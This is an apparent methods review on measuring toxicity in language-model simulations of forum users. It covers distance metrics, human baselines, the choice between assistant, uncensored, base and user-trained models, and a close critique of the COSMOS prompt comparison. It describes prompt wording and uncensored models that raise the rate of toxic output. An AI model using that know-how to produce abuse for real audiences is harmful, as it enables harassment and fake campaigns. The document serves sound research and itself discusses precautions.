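Chance also inflates distances. Even if a model reproduced the human distribution exactly, its sample would differ a little from the human one. With *k* bins, *n* outputs and a very large human sample, the KL divergence would average about (*k* − 1)/(2*n*). For four bins and 100 outputs that is 0.015, ten times the calibrated instruction's 0.0015. The average would fall to 0.0015 only with about 1,000 outputs. A tiny divergence from a small sample is therefore partly luck, and small differences between two good prompts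 may be due to chance.

All these calculations assume independent outputs, but simulated comments often aren't independent. One hundred comments by ten simulated users contain less information than one hundred by a hundred users, because each user has a typical tone. Comments in the same thread also influence each other. One solution is to resample whole users or whole threads many times and see how much the distance varies. Tomašević and colleagues went further and repeated their entire 30-day simulation 30 times, so they could compute the uncertainty from the differences between runs.

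### Comparing people with other people

A distance of zero is an unrealistic target even with unlimited model outputs, because sets of human comments also differ from each other. Comments on the same forum are angrier in some months than in others. To judge whether the gap between simulated and human comments is large, a researcher needs to know how far apart two sets of human comments are.

The simplest way to find out is to split the human data at random into two halves and measure the distance between them. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this with the answers of 85 people to two psychological questionnaires, using earth mover's distance on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Cummins repeated the split 2,000 times and compared the results with those of 252 ways of simulating the same people, which varied in the model, its settings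 and the prompt:

| Questionnaire | Human half against human half (95% range) | Simulated against human, average (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 (0.02–0.09) | 0.19 (0.04–0.36) |
| Gut feelings about racial groups | 0.03 (0.01–0.05) | 0.07 (0.03–0.12) |

A distance of 0.07 is more than twice the distance between two groups of real people, though it might seem excellent without the human column. The best simulations were within the human range. Splitting the data made this easier, because each half had only 42 or 43 people and smaller samples differ more by chance. The distances come from questionnaire answers, so they don't measure toxicity, but the method works for any score.

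In *CARD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated Reddit discussions about credit cards and compared 150 simulated threads with 150 real ones. For the baseline, they drew two sets of real threads, also of 150 each, measured the distances between them, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

Random halves differ only by chance because both come from the same period, while comparing different months also captures real changes in the forum. Tomašević and colleagues did not measure the distance between pairs of months, but they report that average toxicity across their 30 real months had a mean of 0.119 and a standard deviation of 0.020. If the monthly averages are roughly normally distributed, two months picked at random would differ by about 0.023 on average. The simulation's average was 0.143, which is 0.024 above the real mean and so about as far from it as two real months typically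 are from each other.

A researcher who compared one simulation run with one month of Voat could therefore have learned almost nothing from the difference. With 30 runs and 30 months, the 99% confidence intervals for mean toxicity were 0.135–0.151 for the simulation and 0.108–0.129 for Voat. The intervals do not overlap, so the simulation was more toxic on average, but regular users of the forum might not have noticed the difference.

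Statistical tests can't replace this kind of comparison. A small p-value means that a difference as large as the observed one would be unlikely if the two distributions were identical. It depends partly on sample size, so even a trivial difference can produce a small p-value with thousands of comments, while a serious one may go undetected with only a few. Yu and colleagues note that a p-value above 0.05 does not establish that two distributions are equivalent. The best versions of their system passed 91.7% of the tests, compared with at most 37.5% for two older simulators. This is weak evidence of realism, because the system rewrites simulated comments until the same tests no longer detect a difference or it runs out of attempts.

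It is more informative to set the largest acceptable gap in advance, based on how much humans vary, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. If the limit is 2 percentage points in the toxic share, for example, 100 outputs are too few to show that a prompt meets it.

### Errors that an overall match can hide

In another invented example, half the comments are about contentious topics and half about neutral ones:

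| Comments scoring above 0.6 | Human | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Contentious topics | 13% | 7% |
| Neutral topics | 1% | 7% |
| All topics | 7% | 7% |

The overall shares of toxic content are equal, but the simulated users are less toxic than humans about abortion and far more toxic about food. A moderation experiment on this simulation would send half its warnings to users discussing neutral topics such as recipes and films.

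Tomašević and colleagues found that simulated opening posts had an average toxicity of 0.116, almost four times the real 0.031, while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones, at 0.161 against 0.189. These opposite errors partly canceled out in the overall mean. If the simulated opening posts had averaged 0.055, the overall mean would have matched Voat's exactly, even though the opening posts would still have been too toxic and the comments not toxic enough.

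Toxicity can also come from the wrong users. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared simulated cyberbullying conversations with ones from role-play sessions in which real teenagers acted as bullies, victims and their supporters. They calculated the average toxicity of each role and then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how toxicity was divided among the roles:

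| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence across roles | Average error in a role's toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 0.012 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.016 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 0.012–0.016 | 0.155 |

Grok had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence but the largest error. It divided toxicity among the roles in about the right proportions but made everyone much too toxic, while GPT made everyone too mild. The divergence did not reflect these errors because it compared only proportions, so doubling every role's toxicity would not change it. Llama came closest to the right amounts but narrowed the differences between roles and made the bullies' supporters too mild. A low divergence is therefore reassuring only if it is calculated from the toxicity scores themselves, which Kazemi and colleagues did not set out to do.

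Cummins tested whether simulations that match a distribution also simulate individuals accurately. On the gut feelings questionnaire, how well a simulation matched the distribution had almost no correlation with how well it ranked the participants (−0.04). On the other questionnaire, simulations that matched the distribution better also tended to rank participants better. A good overall match therefore doesn't show that individual users are simulated accurately, and researchers who want to simulate particular people have to check them separately. Nudo and colleagues, for example, compare the toxicity of simulated replies with that of the same user's earlier tweets. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) likewise uses Jensen–Shannon divergence only for the overall distribution and separately measures whether simulated people show the traits in their profiles.

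A simulation can match the distribution of toxicity over individual comments but get its distribution across threads wrong. If 10% of comments are abusive, for example, they could be scattered across every discussion or concentrated in a tenth of them. *ThreadBench* (2026), a collection of 9,817 real Reddit discussions for testing simulators, therefore uses 12 measures that each give one score per thread, and compares the distributions of these scores. Yu and colleagues do the same with the proportion of impolite comments in each thread.

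There is a simple way to bring such errors into the distance itself. The researcher calculates the distance separately for each group, such as a topic or a type of text, and averages the results, weighted by group size:

within-group distance = Σ *w_g* × *D*(*P_g*, *Q_g*)

Here *w_g* is the group's share of all comments, and *D* is KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence or earth mover's distance. If each group has the same share of the human and simulated comments, the within-group distance cannot be smaller than the overall one. In the example with the two topics, the earth mover's distance between toxic and non-toxic shares is zero overall but 0.06 within groups. Measuring within groups requires a larger sample. Dividing 1,000 comments evenly among 20 topics leaves 50 for each. With a true toxic share of 8%, the margin of error for a single topic is about 7.5 percentage points either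 way.

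## Choosing a model: assistant, uncensored or trained on users

A researcher has to choose a model before wording an instruction about toxic language, because some models refuse such instructions and others can't follow instructions at all. The COSMOS and Voat papers both use uncensored models. Neither compares its model with an ordinary assistant model, so their results can't show that an uncensored one was necessary.

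### Four kinds of model

| Model | How human the writing is | Following instructions | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant model | Often polite and uniform | Usually good | A fee for each request | Poor, because the provider can change the model |
| Uncensored open model | Few refusals, but often an assistant's style | Varies | Computers to run it | Good |
| Base model | Varied, sometimes erratic | Poor | Computers, plus discarded outputs | Good |
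| Model trained on users | Close to the users it learned from | Good only for the tasks in its training | Training, unless someone has released a suitable model | Good |

A hosted assistant model runs on its provider's computers. It is the easiest option to set up, and it can usually handle a long prompt that combines a profile, a thread and formatting rules. But if the provider changes or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the study exactly.

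If a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are downloadable, researchers can store them, run the model on their own computers and fix the random seed, so that others can rerun the simulation later. Tomašević and colleagues avoided commercial services partly for this reason. Uncensored models generally have downloadable weights, but Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have all released assistant models with downloadable weights too, so being able to rerun a simulation is not a reason to choose an uncensored model over an assistant.

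Uncensored models don't always follow instructions well. COSMOS runs on an uncensored version of SOLAR-10B, a model with about 10 billion parameters. With the prompt Fidone and colleagues chose, about 28% of SOLAR's outputs lacked correct formatting tags around the post or comment, so the simulator had to stop other users from replying to those texts.

Base models continue a text instead of following instructions in it. If the prompt ends with "Decide whether to insult anyone", a base model might add another instruction. Calibrated instructions are therefore of little use, and the researcher has to set the tone with the text the model continues, such as a thread in which people are already arguing.

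*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) describes one way to give a base model a profile. The model writes a life story in answer to an open question such as "Tell me about yourself". The researcher then puts this story before the survey question or conversation for the model to continue. Kang calls base models "Human–Language Mixture Models" because they learn from text by millions of people and can continue in any of their voices. Kang argues that many reported failures of simulated users come from asking an assistant model to play a user, rather than from a limit of language models in general.

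Researchers can also train a model specifically to write as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a base version of Meta's Llama 3 on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT, teaching it to predict the person's messages instead of the chatbot's. Training the resulting model, UserLM-8b, took 227 hours on four graphics processors, but the team released it, so others can run it without repeating the training.

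UserLM-8b was trained on messages from people asking a chatbot for help, who behave differently from people arguing with strangers about abortion. A forum simulation would probably need a similar model trained on forum threads. Pagan and colleagues came close to this by training their models further on real users' replies. This helped some of the assistant models but made several base models easier to tell from humans.

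### How COSMOS chose SOLAR

Fidone and colleagues wanted a model that was open, uncensored, reasonably small and able to follow instructions. They found three candidates, based on Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-13B and SOLAR-10B, and compared their perplexity on a sample of Reddit comments from PANDORA.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens,

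perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens))

where *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens) is the probability that the model gave to token *i*. If a comment has four tokens, for example, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 11.9. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

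| Candidate | Perplexity on PANDORA | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B variant | 53.63 | 1.9% |
| Vicuna-13B variant | 24.09 | 4.2% |
| SOLAR-10B variant | 22.50 | 4.4% |

The last column is one divided by the perplexity. SOLAR did best, but only slightly better than Vicuna. Fidone and colleagues also preferred it because it had fewer parameters, so each comment took less compute to generate, and because earlier research had found it good at simulating personality. Compute matters in an experiment of this size. Thirty users each wrote 50 times in five simulations, and the team repeated every simulation under eight moderation strategies, producing up to 67,500 posts and comments.

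Perplexity is a reasonable way to rule out a model that predicts Reddit comments very badly, but it barely measures toxicity because toxic words are a small part of what people write. Suppose that one token in 200 is a swear word or an insult, and that two models make identical predictions except that one gives these tokens a tenth of the probability the other does. Its perplexity would be only 1.2% higher, or 22.76 instead of 22.50. The gap between SOLAR and Vicuna was 7%, so a model far less likely to swear could easily have had the lower perplexity.

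Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts other people's comments, while a simulation depends on what the model writes itself. SOLAR had the lowest perplexity of the three models but wrote almost no toxic comments under the silent instruction. The other two COSMOS instructions made it much more toxic without changing its weights, so its perplexity on the PANDORA sample stayed the same.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but it depends on the context the researcher provides. When Naous and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3 8B on people's messages to ChatGPT, its perplexity was 98.29 with no description of what the person wanted and 48.13 with a short summary. Models may also split the same text into different tokens, which makes their perplexities hard to compare, and a model may score well partly because its training data included the test comments.

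A more direct test would be to have each candidate model write comments under the prompts that the simulation will use, then compare the toxicity distribution of those comments with that of human comments. Fidone and colleagues did this to choose among their three instructions, but only with SOLAR.

### Assistant and base models against human text

The fairest way to study the effect of assistant training is to compare the base and assistant versions of the same model. Kang did this for seven pairs, including models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model had to continue conversations from five collections, one of which came from Reddit. The table shows some of the Reddit results, converted to perplexity:

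| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, assistant | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant trained to reason | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Both base models predicted human replies better than their assistant versions did. The difference was modest for Mistral and very large for Qwen, whose assistant version predicted its own replies very well but human replies very poorly.

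Kang argues that a good simulator should predict human replies about as well as its own. By that standard, the results are less favorable to base models than Kang suggests. The base version of Mistral had a perplexity 1.6 times as high for its own replies as for human ones, which means it wrote more erratically than people do. The assistant version had a smaller gap in the other direction, with a perplexity 1.3 times as high for human replies as for its own.

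Kang also used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two collections of texts overlap in content and style. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of chatbot conversations, while assistant models scored substantially lower. On Reddit, the base models also gave more varied replies to the same thread. These are good reasons to consider a base model for a forum simulation, but the comparison did not include toxicity scores. A collection could get a high MAUVE score even if it lacked the most abusive few percent of comments.

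Naous and colleagues, however, found that the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted people's messages to chatbots worse than the assistant version did. On the PRISM collection, the base version's perplexity was 40.86 and the assistant version's was 36.29, even when both had a summary of the person's goal. One possible reason is that these models also had to predict opening messages, while Kang's always had some earlier conversation to continue. Base models were still the better starting point for training on users.

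Pagan and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence because their comparison covered social platforms and toxicity. When the prompt described the user in words, a trained classifier distinguished human from model replies at least 85% of the time for every model. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related earlier posts reduced it by another 2 to 10. With the best prompts, accuracy was mostly between 75% and 85% for base models, and the gap between base and assistant models was much smaller.

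Examples of a person's writing can therefore greatly reduce the difference between models. Even with the better prompts, though, toxicity remained among the three most useful clues for telling human from model replies on X and Reddit. Model size didn't help much either, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no harder to detect than the small models.

Yi and colleagues found that general chat ability did not reliably predict how well a model could play a villain. The top model on a chatbot leaderboard may therefore be a poor choice for playing a troll.

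Assistant models can also slip out of the role. Naous and colleagues had a simulated user ask a chatbot a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering in only 39% of cases, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b. In another test, the chatbot suggested changing the subject. UserLM-8b stuck to its original question in 95% of cases and GPT-4o in 71%. A simulated user that drops its question so easily is unlikely to keep a quarrel going.

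GPT-4o failed these tests even though Naous and colleagues had prompted it to write short messages, make occasional typos and spread information over several turns. A detector of machine-written text put the average probability that a message was written by a human at 3% for GPT-4o, 80% for UserLM-8b and 90% for real users. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer assistant models may be better at staying in role.

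None of these comparisons included an uncensored version of an assistant model. They show that assistant training changes how models write, but not whether making a model refuse less often undoes the change.

### Do uncensored models restore the missing toxicity?

The main argument for uncensored models is that assistant models are most likely to refuse or soften the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Suppose an uncensored model would write 100 comments, eight of which score above 0.6. An assistant version refuses to write four of the eight and softens two others until they score below 0.6. The simulation then has 96 comments, and only 2.1% of them score above 0.6 instead of 8%.

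Tomašević and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They chose an uncensored model, Dolphin, to avoid the tendency toward courtesy and consensus. They say they made this choice for realism and do not intend it as a policy statement about how models should behave.

The argument holds only if refusals and softening cause the missing toxicity. A researcher can roughly check this by counting refusals. If the model refuses often, the researcher may need another model. If it accepts every request but still writes politely, changing the instruction is easier and more likely to work. SOLAR's behavior in COSMOS fits the second case.

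The distribution of toxicity scores should exclude refusals. An output such as "I can't help with that" gets a low toxicity score, so if a simulator publishes refusals as comments, its output will seem more polite than the comments the model actually wrote. Discarding refusals without reporting them is no better, because readers then can't see which profiles and topics the model refused to write about.

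Uncensored models may also keep an assistant's habits of speech. In one COSMOS conversation, a user posts an obscene rant about women's rights, and another user agrees in a reply organized like a chatbot's answer. It begins "I couldn't agree more", restates the offensive argument in complete sentences and ends with a hashtag.

The Voat simulation had a similar weakness. Tomašević and colleagues mapped its comments by meaning and compared them with real ones. Even in the run that matched best, the simulated comments formed several tight clusters around the edges of the real ones. The simulated users discussed the right topics, but their comments were less varied. Dolphin, an uncensored model, also made opening posts too toxic and comments not toxic enough.

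An uncensored model can also err in the other direction, because the data used to tune it may have made it abusive by default. Researchers often can't check whether it has. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that descriptions of open models were often incomplete. Some left out what the model could do or whether it had safeguards. They also count base models without safeguards as uncensored, so the label doesn't show whether a model can follow instructions.

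Tomašević and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary comparison is still missing. They propose running the same tests on the same platform with uncensored models, ordinary assistant models and models trained to be less agreeable. This would improve substantially on present evidence, especially if the models were built on the same base model. Otherwise, a difference between Dolphin and GPT, for example, could come from their size or original training data.

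A small version of the experiment would be fairly cheap to run. The researcher would give an assistant model and an uncensored model built on the same base the same profiles, threads and instructions, then score their comments with the same classifier. With 1,000 independent comments from each model and a true toxic share of 8% for both, chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than 2.4 percentage points. The researcher could also test the base model, but it would need a different prompt, which might account for any difference.

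### What assistant models may write

Some assistant models can clearly produce enough toxic language, contrary to another assumption behind the case for uncensored models. Google's models exceeded the human level in Nudo and colleagues' study, and Grok-2 did in Kazemi and colleagues'. Both studies used models that are now old, so researchers should test current ones before concluding that they are too polite.

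Developers' published rules can allow crude language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) lets users ask for crude language or profanity. In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, avoiding swearing was a default. Users could override it without mentioning swearing, for instance by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, so researchers should check the current text.

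Much of what classifiers count as toxic isn't profanity, so rules about profanity aren't enough to guide the choice of model. An assistant model may write "Who the hell closed Mill Road?" but refuse to write a comment attacking immigrants. Researchers should therefore test each kind of toxic language separately, using the service they plan to use for the study, since the provider may add its own filters or usage rules.

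A researcher can therefore begin with an assistant model, preferably one with downloadable weights, and try several instructions and some examples of real comments. If the output still lacks the most toxic comments and the model often refuses, an uncensored model is worth testing. If the model rarely refuses but sounds like a chatbot, a base model or one trained on forum users' posts is a better candidate.

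Kang also tested Tandem, a compromise between base and assistant models. A base model writes several possible replies, and an assistant model picks one without changing it. The chosen replies were nearly as varied and humanlike as the base model's own. The method takes more computation because most of the replies are discarded, and it could bring the politeness problem back if the assistant model tends to pick the nicest reply. Anyone using Tandem for a forum simulation would have to instruct the assistant model to pick the reply that best fits the profile, and check how toxic the chosen replies are.

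### Risks and precautions

A model that will write abuse for a researcher will also write it for anyone else with access. Lin and colleagues identified more than 11,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had over a million downloads each. They also found such models behind applications for malicious code, hacking and sexual role-play, some of it involving children. Research on simulated users accounts for little of the use of uncensored models, but a team that put its own on a public chat page would add to the problem.

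Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM-8b may be more prone to toxic language than an assistant model, and that current detectors have trouble recognizing its messages as machine-written. The realism that makes a model trained to write like forum users useful in a simulation could also make it useful for harassment or fake grassroots campaigns.

The most basic precaution is to keep simulated users away from real ones. Tomašević and colleagues ran their simulation in a closed environment, with a fixed list of links and no live news feed. Researchers can also restrict access to the model, log its use and prevent simulated accounts from posting to real platforms.

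Fidone and colleagues combined statistics from real people into fictional users, so the abuse in COSMOS doesn't appear under a real person's name. When a simulation uses actual accounts, a model could write a racist reply under someone's username, and readers could mistake it for a real post if the researchers publish it. Replacing usernames before publication helps, but a distinctive biography or writing style may still identify the person.

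Releasing the simulated comments lets other researchers check the results or rescore the comments with another classifier, but the comments can also offend readers, repeat slurs about real groups, and end up in the training data of other models. Tomašević and colleagues published their results with a warning that they contain toxic language and should be handled responsibly. For more extreme material, a team could publish the scores and prompts, label the comments as machine-written, and give the full texts only to researchers who agree not to redistribute them.

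Teams should also check a model's license before they use it. At least a quarter of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found in web applications were being used in violation of their licenses. People who label toxic comments by hand should know what to expect, be able to skip comments or stop, and see no more of the material than the study needs.

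## Saying nothing, permitting and calibrating: the comparison in COSMOS

After choosing SOLAR, Fidone and colleagues compared three prompt templates, which said nothing about toxic language (no_tox), permitted it (yes_tox) or calibrated it (cal_tox). The share of toxic texts SOLAR produced ranged from almost zero to more than a quarter, depending on the template. The calibrated template came closest to the human comments in PANDORA and became the COSMOS prompt.

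The comparison in COSMOS is the most direct evidence available on how to word an instruction about toxic language. But it is a small part of a paper about moderation, and some details needed to interpret it are missing or contradictory.

### How the test worked

Each prompt gave the uncensored SOLAR-10B model a profile to play. Fidone and colleagues wrote 30 profiles for COSMOS. They sampled 25 combinations of Big Five scores from PANDORA, then added five unusual combinations that an outlier-detection algorithm picked out. The prompt stated each trait in words, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

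Some prompts asked for a new post and others for a comment on a thread. COSMOS has 20 topics for posts, half of them potentially contentious.

Fidone and colleagues filled the templates at random, generated texts, and scored them with Perspective API. They compared the templates on speed and length, correct formatting, variety of vocabulary, the share of texts scoring above 0.6, and the KL divergence from PANDORA's toxicity distribution.

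### What the three templates say

All three templates tell the model that it is role-playing a user of a social network, and all three ask for at most 100 words between a pair of formatting tags. The differences are in the final instructions. For a comment, they are:

| | Silent | Permissive | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | No mention | "You are allowed to use toxic language", "if you want to" | "Decide if you want to use toxic language" |
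| Basis for the choice | None | None | "your personality and the context of the thread" |
| Examples of toxic language | None | Swears, insults, obscenity, personal attacks | Swears, insults, obscenities, identity attacks |
| Request to write | "Write a comment" | "Write a comment" | "Suppose you want to write a comment", then "Write the comment" |
| Length | "short", up to 100 words | "short", up to 100 words | Up to 100 words |

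The permissive and calibrated templates both mention toxic language, give examples of it and leave the choice to the model. The calibrated template makes this choice a separate step and ties it to the personality and the thread. But it also changes one of the examples, drops the word "short" and introduces the task differently. Any of these changes could have affected the result.

COSMOS can also insert an earlier moderation message into a user's prompt. The calibrated template then includes an instruction for the model to also consider "past moderation" when deciding on toxic language. The silent and permissive templates have no equivalent instruction.

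### The results

| Measure | Silent | Permissive | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from PANDORA | 1.37 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Texts scoring above 0.6 | 0.03% | 27.43% | 8.12% |
| Correctly formatted texts | 84.95% | 85.15% | 71.66% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| Average full output, in tokens | 78.20 | 83.36 | 62.69 |
| Average time per text, in seconds | 2.89 | 3.24 | 2.47 |

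With the silent template, only 0.03% of texts were toxic enough to trigger a moderation message. One COSMOS simulation contains 1,500 posts and comments, so most simulations would contain no such text. The permissive template would trigger about 411 moderation messages per simulation, and the calibrated template about 122.

When the prompt permitted toxic language, the model's whole distribution of toxicity scores shifted upward, a change Fidone and colleagues describe as drastic. The calibrated template kept most texts at low scores but restored the upper tail, giving the distribution roughly the same shape as PANDORA's.

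The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so a higher value means a more varied vocabulary. The calibrated template scored highest, but by a small margin. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur while new ones become rarer. Fidone and colleagues calculated it on each template's combined outputs, and the calibrated outputs were the shortest, so length may explain part of the difference.

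The calibrated template was worse at formatting, with nearly twice the error rate of either of the others.

### Why might permission make the model too toxic?

Fidone and colleagues suggest that permission alone likely leaves the model unable to adjust its language to the user's profile and the conversation, but they did not test this. The permissive prompt contains the profile and the thread, but no instruction to use them when deciding whether to be toxic.

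If the conjecture is right, toxic texts under the permissive template should come from agreeable and disagreeable users at similar rates, and appear in conversations about food nearly as often as in conversations about abortion. Under the calibrated template, they should cluster among disagreeable users and in conversations on heated topics. If toxicity follows the profile equally well under both templates, the calibrated wording simply lowers the overall level. Fidone and colleagues report how toxicity varies with personality only for the full simulations, which all used the calibrated template.

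Another plausible explanation is that a model trained to follow instructions may treat "You are allowed to use toxic language" as a hint that the researcher wants toxic language, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. The calibrated template mentions toxic language too, but because it says "decide if", a polite comment follows the instruction just as well as a toxic one.

The separate decision step might also help without any reference to personality. If so, it probably did not work by making the model reason in writing. The calibrated outputs averaged 63 tokens, and the posts and comments inside them averaged 56, which leaves room for little more than the tags.

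Results from Nudo and colleagues suggest that giving a model something to calibrate on isn't always enough. Even when the prompt included a person's own tweets, nearly all the models wrote replies that usually scored above the middle of that person's toxicity range. Replies from Google's Gemini models clustered around the most toxic of the tweets they had been shown. These were different models, and the prompt never mentioned toxic language, so the result doesn't refute the conjecture about SOLAR. But the result makes it risky to assume that every prompt that refers to the user's character will produce the right amount of toxicity.

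### Which template left the topic open?

The paper is inconsistent about which template lets the user choose the topic of a new post. According to the appendix text, it is the permissive template. In the printed templates, however, the permissive one assigns a topic, and the wording "a topic of your choice" appears in the silent one.

The contradiction matters because topic affects toxicity. If the printed version is correct, SOLAR could have written about pleasant subjects instead of abortion and gun control under the silent template, which would explain part of its politeness. If the text is correct, the permissive template's high toxicity might partly reflect SOLAR's choice of topics. The comment prompts don't have this problem, but the published results combine posts and comments, so readers can't separate them.

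The comparison of comments also depends on where the threads in their prompts came from, because a hostile thread invites a hostile reply. The comparison is fairer if all three templates received the same threads. If each template's comments instead answered posts written with that template, the permissive comments would have faced ruder posts than comments from the template that doesn't mention toxic language, widening the gap between them. The only detail in the appendix about this is that the prompts were "randomly filled".

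The moderation messages may also have affected the calibrated result. Fidone and colleagues tested each template "and variant", and the calibrated template has variants with and without an earlier moderation message. If the 8.12% includes both, some simulated users had just received a warning about their language. Users in COSMOS's unmoderated conversations never receive one, so their toxicity could be higher than in the test.

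### How many texts did the model write?

Fidone and colleagues say they ran 50 inferences for each template and variant. An inference normally means one generated text, so each template would have produced 100 texts, or 200 if it had separate variants with moderation messages. Those totals are too small to produce the reported percentages. One toxic text in 100 is 1%, and a share that rounds to 0.03% requires at least 2,858 texts.

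The type-token ratios also suggest a much larger number of outputs. Two hundred silent outputs would contain at most about 15,600 words, so a ratio of 0.031 would mean fewer than 500 different words, too few for an ordinary collection of posts on 20 topics.

A test of SOLAR's settings in the same appendix offers a possible answer. For that test, Fidone and colleagues filled 50 prompts and generated 50 texts from each. If they did the same here for posts and comments, with and without moderation messages, each template produced 10,000 texts. That total would fit every percentage in the table, and 0.03% would be three toxic texts. But this is a guess, and 10,000 texts from 200 prompts would contain much less information than one text from each of 10,000 prompts.

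The main ranking doesn't depend on the answer. Even with only 100 independent texts per template, the gap of 19 percentage points between the permissive and calibrated shares would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. But the answer does affect how to interpret the match with PANDORA. With 100 texts and ten bins, chance alone would produce a KL divergence of about 0.045, so 0.07 would be nearly as low as could be expected. With 10,000 independent texts, chance would contribute less than 0.001, and 0.07 would indicate a real but modest difference from the human comments.

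### How close is a KL divergence of 0.07?

Fidone and colleagues don't report the bins or the order of the two distributions. PANDORA presumably has comments at every level of toxicity, while the silent template produced almost none at the top, and empty bins there could make the divergence infinite. Since the divergence for the silent template was 1.37, they must have used wide bins, applied smoothing, or put the simulated distribution first.

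The calibrated template would probably rank first with either order, because its lead is so large. It is less certain that the permissive template came closer to PANDORA than the silent one, because the order and the bins can reverse such a ranking.

Even when the divergence is low, the share of toxic texts, which determines how often COSMOS's moderator acts, can be far from the human share. The results table doesn't include PANDORA's own share of texts above 0.6. Merging bins can never raise KL divergence, so the reported value limits what that share can be, assuming that one of the bin boundaries is at 0.6. With 8.12% of the simulated texts above the threshold, a divergence of 0.07 allows a human share from about 2% to 20%, whichever distribution comes first in the calculation. The calibrated template could produce four times as many toxic texts as PANDORA contains, or fewer than half as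 many, and still score 0.07. The published plots of the distributions make such a large error look unlikely, but including the human share in the table would have removed the doubt.

### Could the match be partly luck?

Fidone and colleagues chose the topics themselves, and they acknowledge that contentious ones "can play a pivotal role" in how toxic the simulation becomes. Suppose the calibrated template produces 14% toxic texts on contentious topics and 2% on neutral ones. The overall share would be 5% if a quarter of the topics were contentious, 8% if half were, and 11% if three quarters were. The same instruction could therefore look too polite, about right or too toxic, depending on the list of topics. Nothing suggests that half of PANDORA's comments concern subjects like abortion and immigration.

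The profiles matter for the same reason, particularly with an instruction to consider personality. Of the 30 users in COSMOS, 20 have low or very low agreeableness, and only seven have high or very high. This partly reflects PANDORA's users, who tend to be less agreeable than average. But the five outliers were added on purpose, and a more typical set of users would probably have led to fewer toxic texts.

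The close match was found with one model, one template, 30 profiles and 20 topics. It may not carry over to another simulation, though this doesn't make the calibrated template a bad choice.

### The badly formatted outputs

Simulated users can't reply to badly formatted texts, so the share of toxic texts they respond to may differ from the share in the table. If the 8.12% refers to all calibrated outputs, the toxic share among correctly formatted ones could be from 0% to 11.3%, depending on how many toxic texts had formatting errors.

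When the moderated version of a text is badly formatted, COSMOS replaces it with the unmoderated version. This keeps the moderated and unmoderated conversations parallel but also makes them more alike, so moderation may appear less effective than it was.

In the full simulations, Fidone and colleagues grouped the posts and comments by meaning and found that about 7% were repetitive and didn't resemble believable social media content. These texts still receive toxicity scores, so a good match with PANDORA can include texts that no user would write.

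### Toxicity before and after moderation

COSMOS is meant to show how moderation changes behavior. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Causal* that a simulator is good enough for decisions about moderation if it reproduces the real rate of harmful outcomes both with and without the intervention. The template test covers only half of this requirement, because the match with PANDORA concerns a single rate.

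A match of this kind can guarantee little, as an experiment with simulated players in strategic games shows. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, gave GPT-4.1 sixteen different profiles and had it play repeated games in which each player could cooperate or not. Average cooperation fell within a broad reference range in three of four conditions and missed it by only 0.011 in the fourth. When the game became more likely to continue, cooperation rose by an estimated 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 17 to a rise of 33, so the experiment barely constrained how the players responded to this change. Games are very different from comment sections, but the same gap exists in COSMOS, where simulated users can be as rude as real ones on average and still react quite differently to a warning.

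The calibrated template explicitly tells the model to consider past moderation when deciding whether to use toxic language, so a drop in toxicity after a warning could partly result from the model following that instruction. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested whether models reproduce classic psychological effects such as conformity, acknowledges a similar weakness in its personality descriptions, whose wording overlapped with several of the behaviors it measured.

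### Corrections, replications and the nearest comparison

The version in the AAAI proceedings, published on March 14, 2026, gives the same three KL values. The table of results and the templates are printed only in the extended version's appendices. The proceedings version links to a public code repository, the natural place to look for the exact prompts and the number of texts. Nobody appears to have published a correction or an independent replication by early December 2026.

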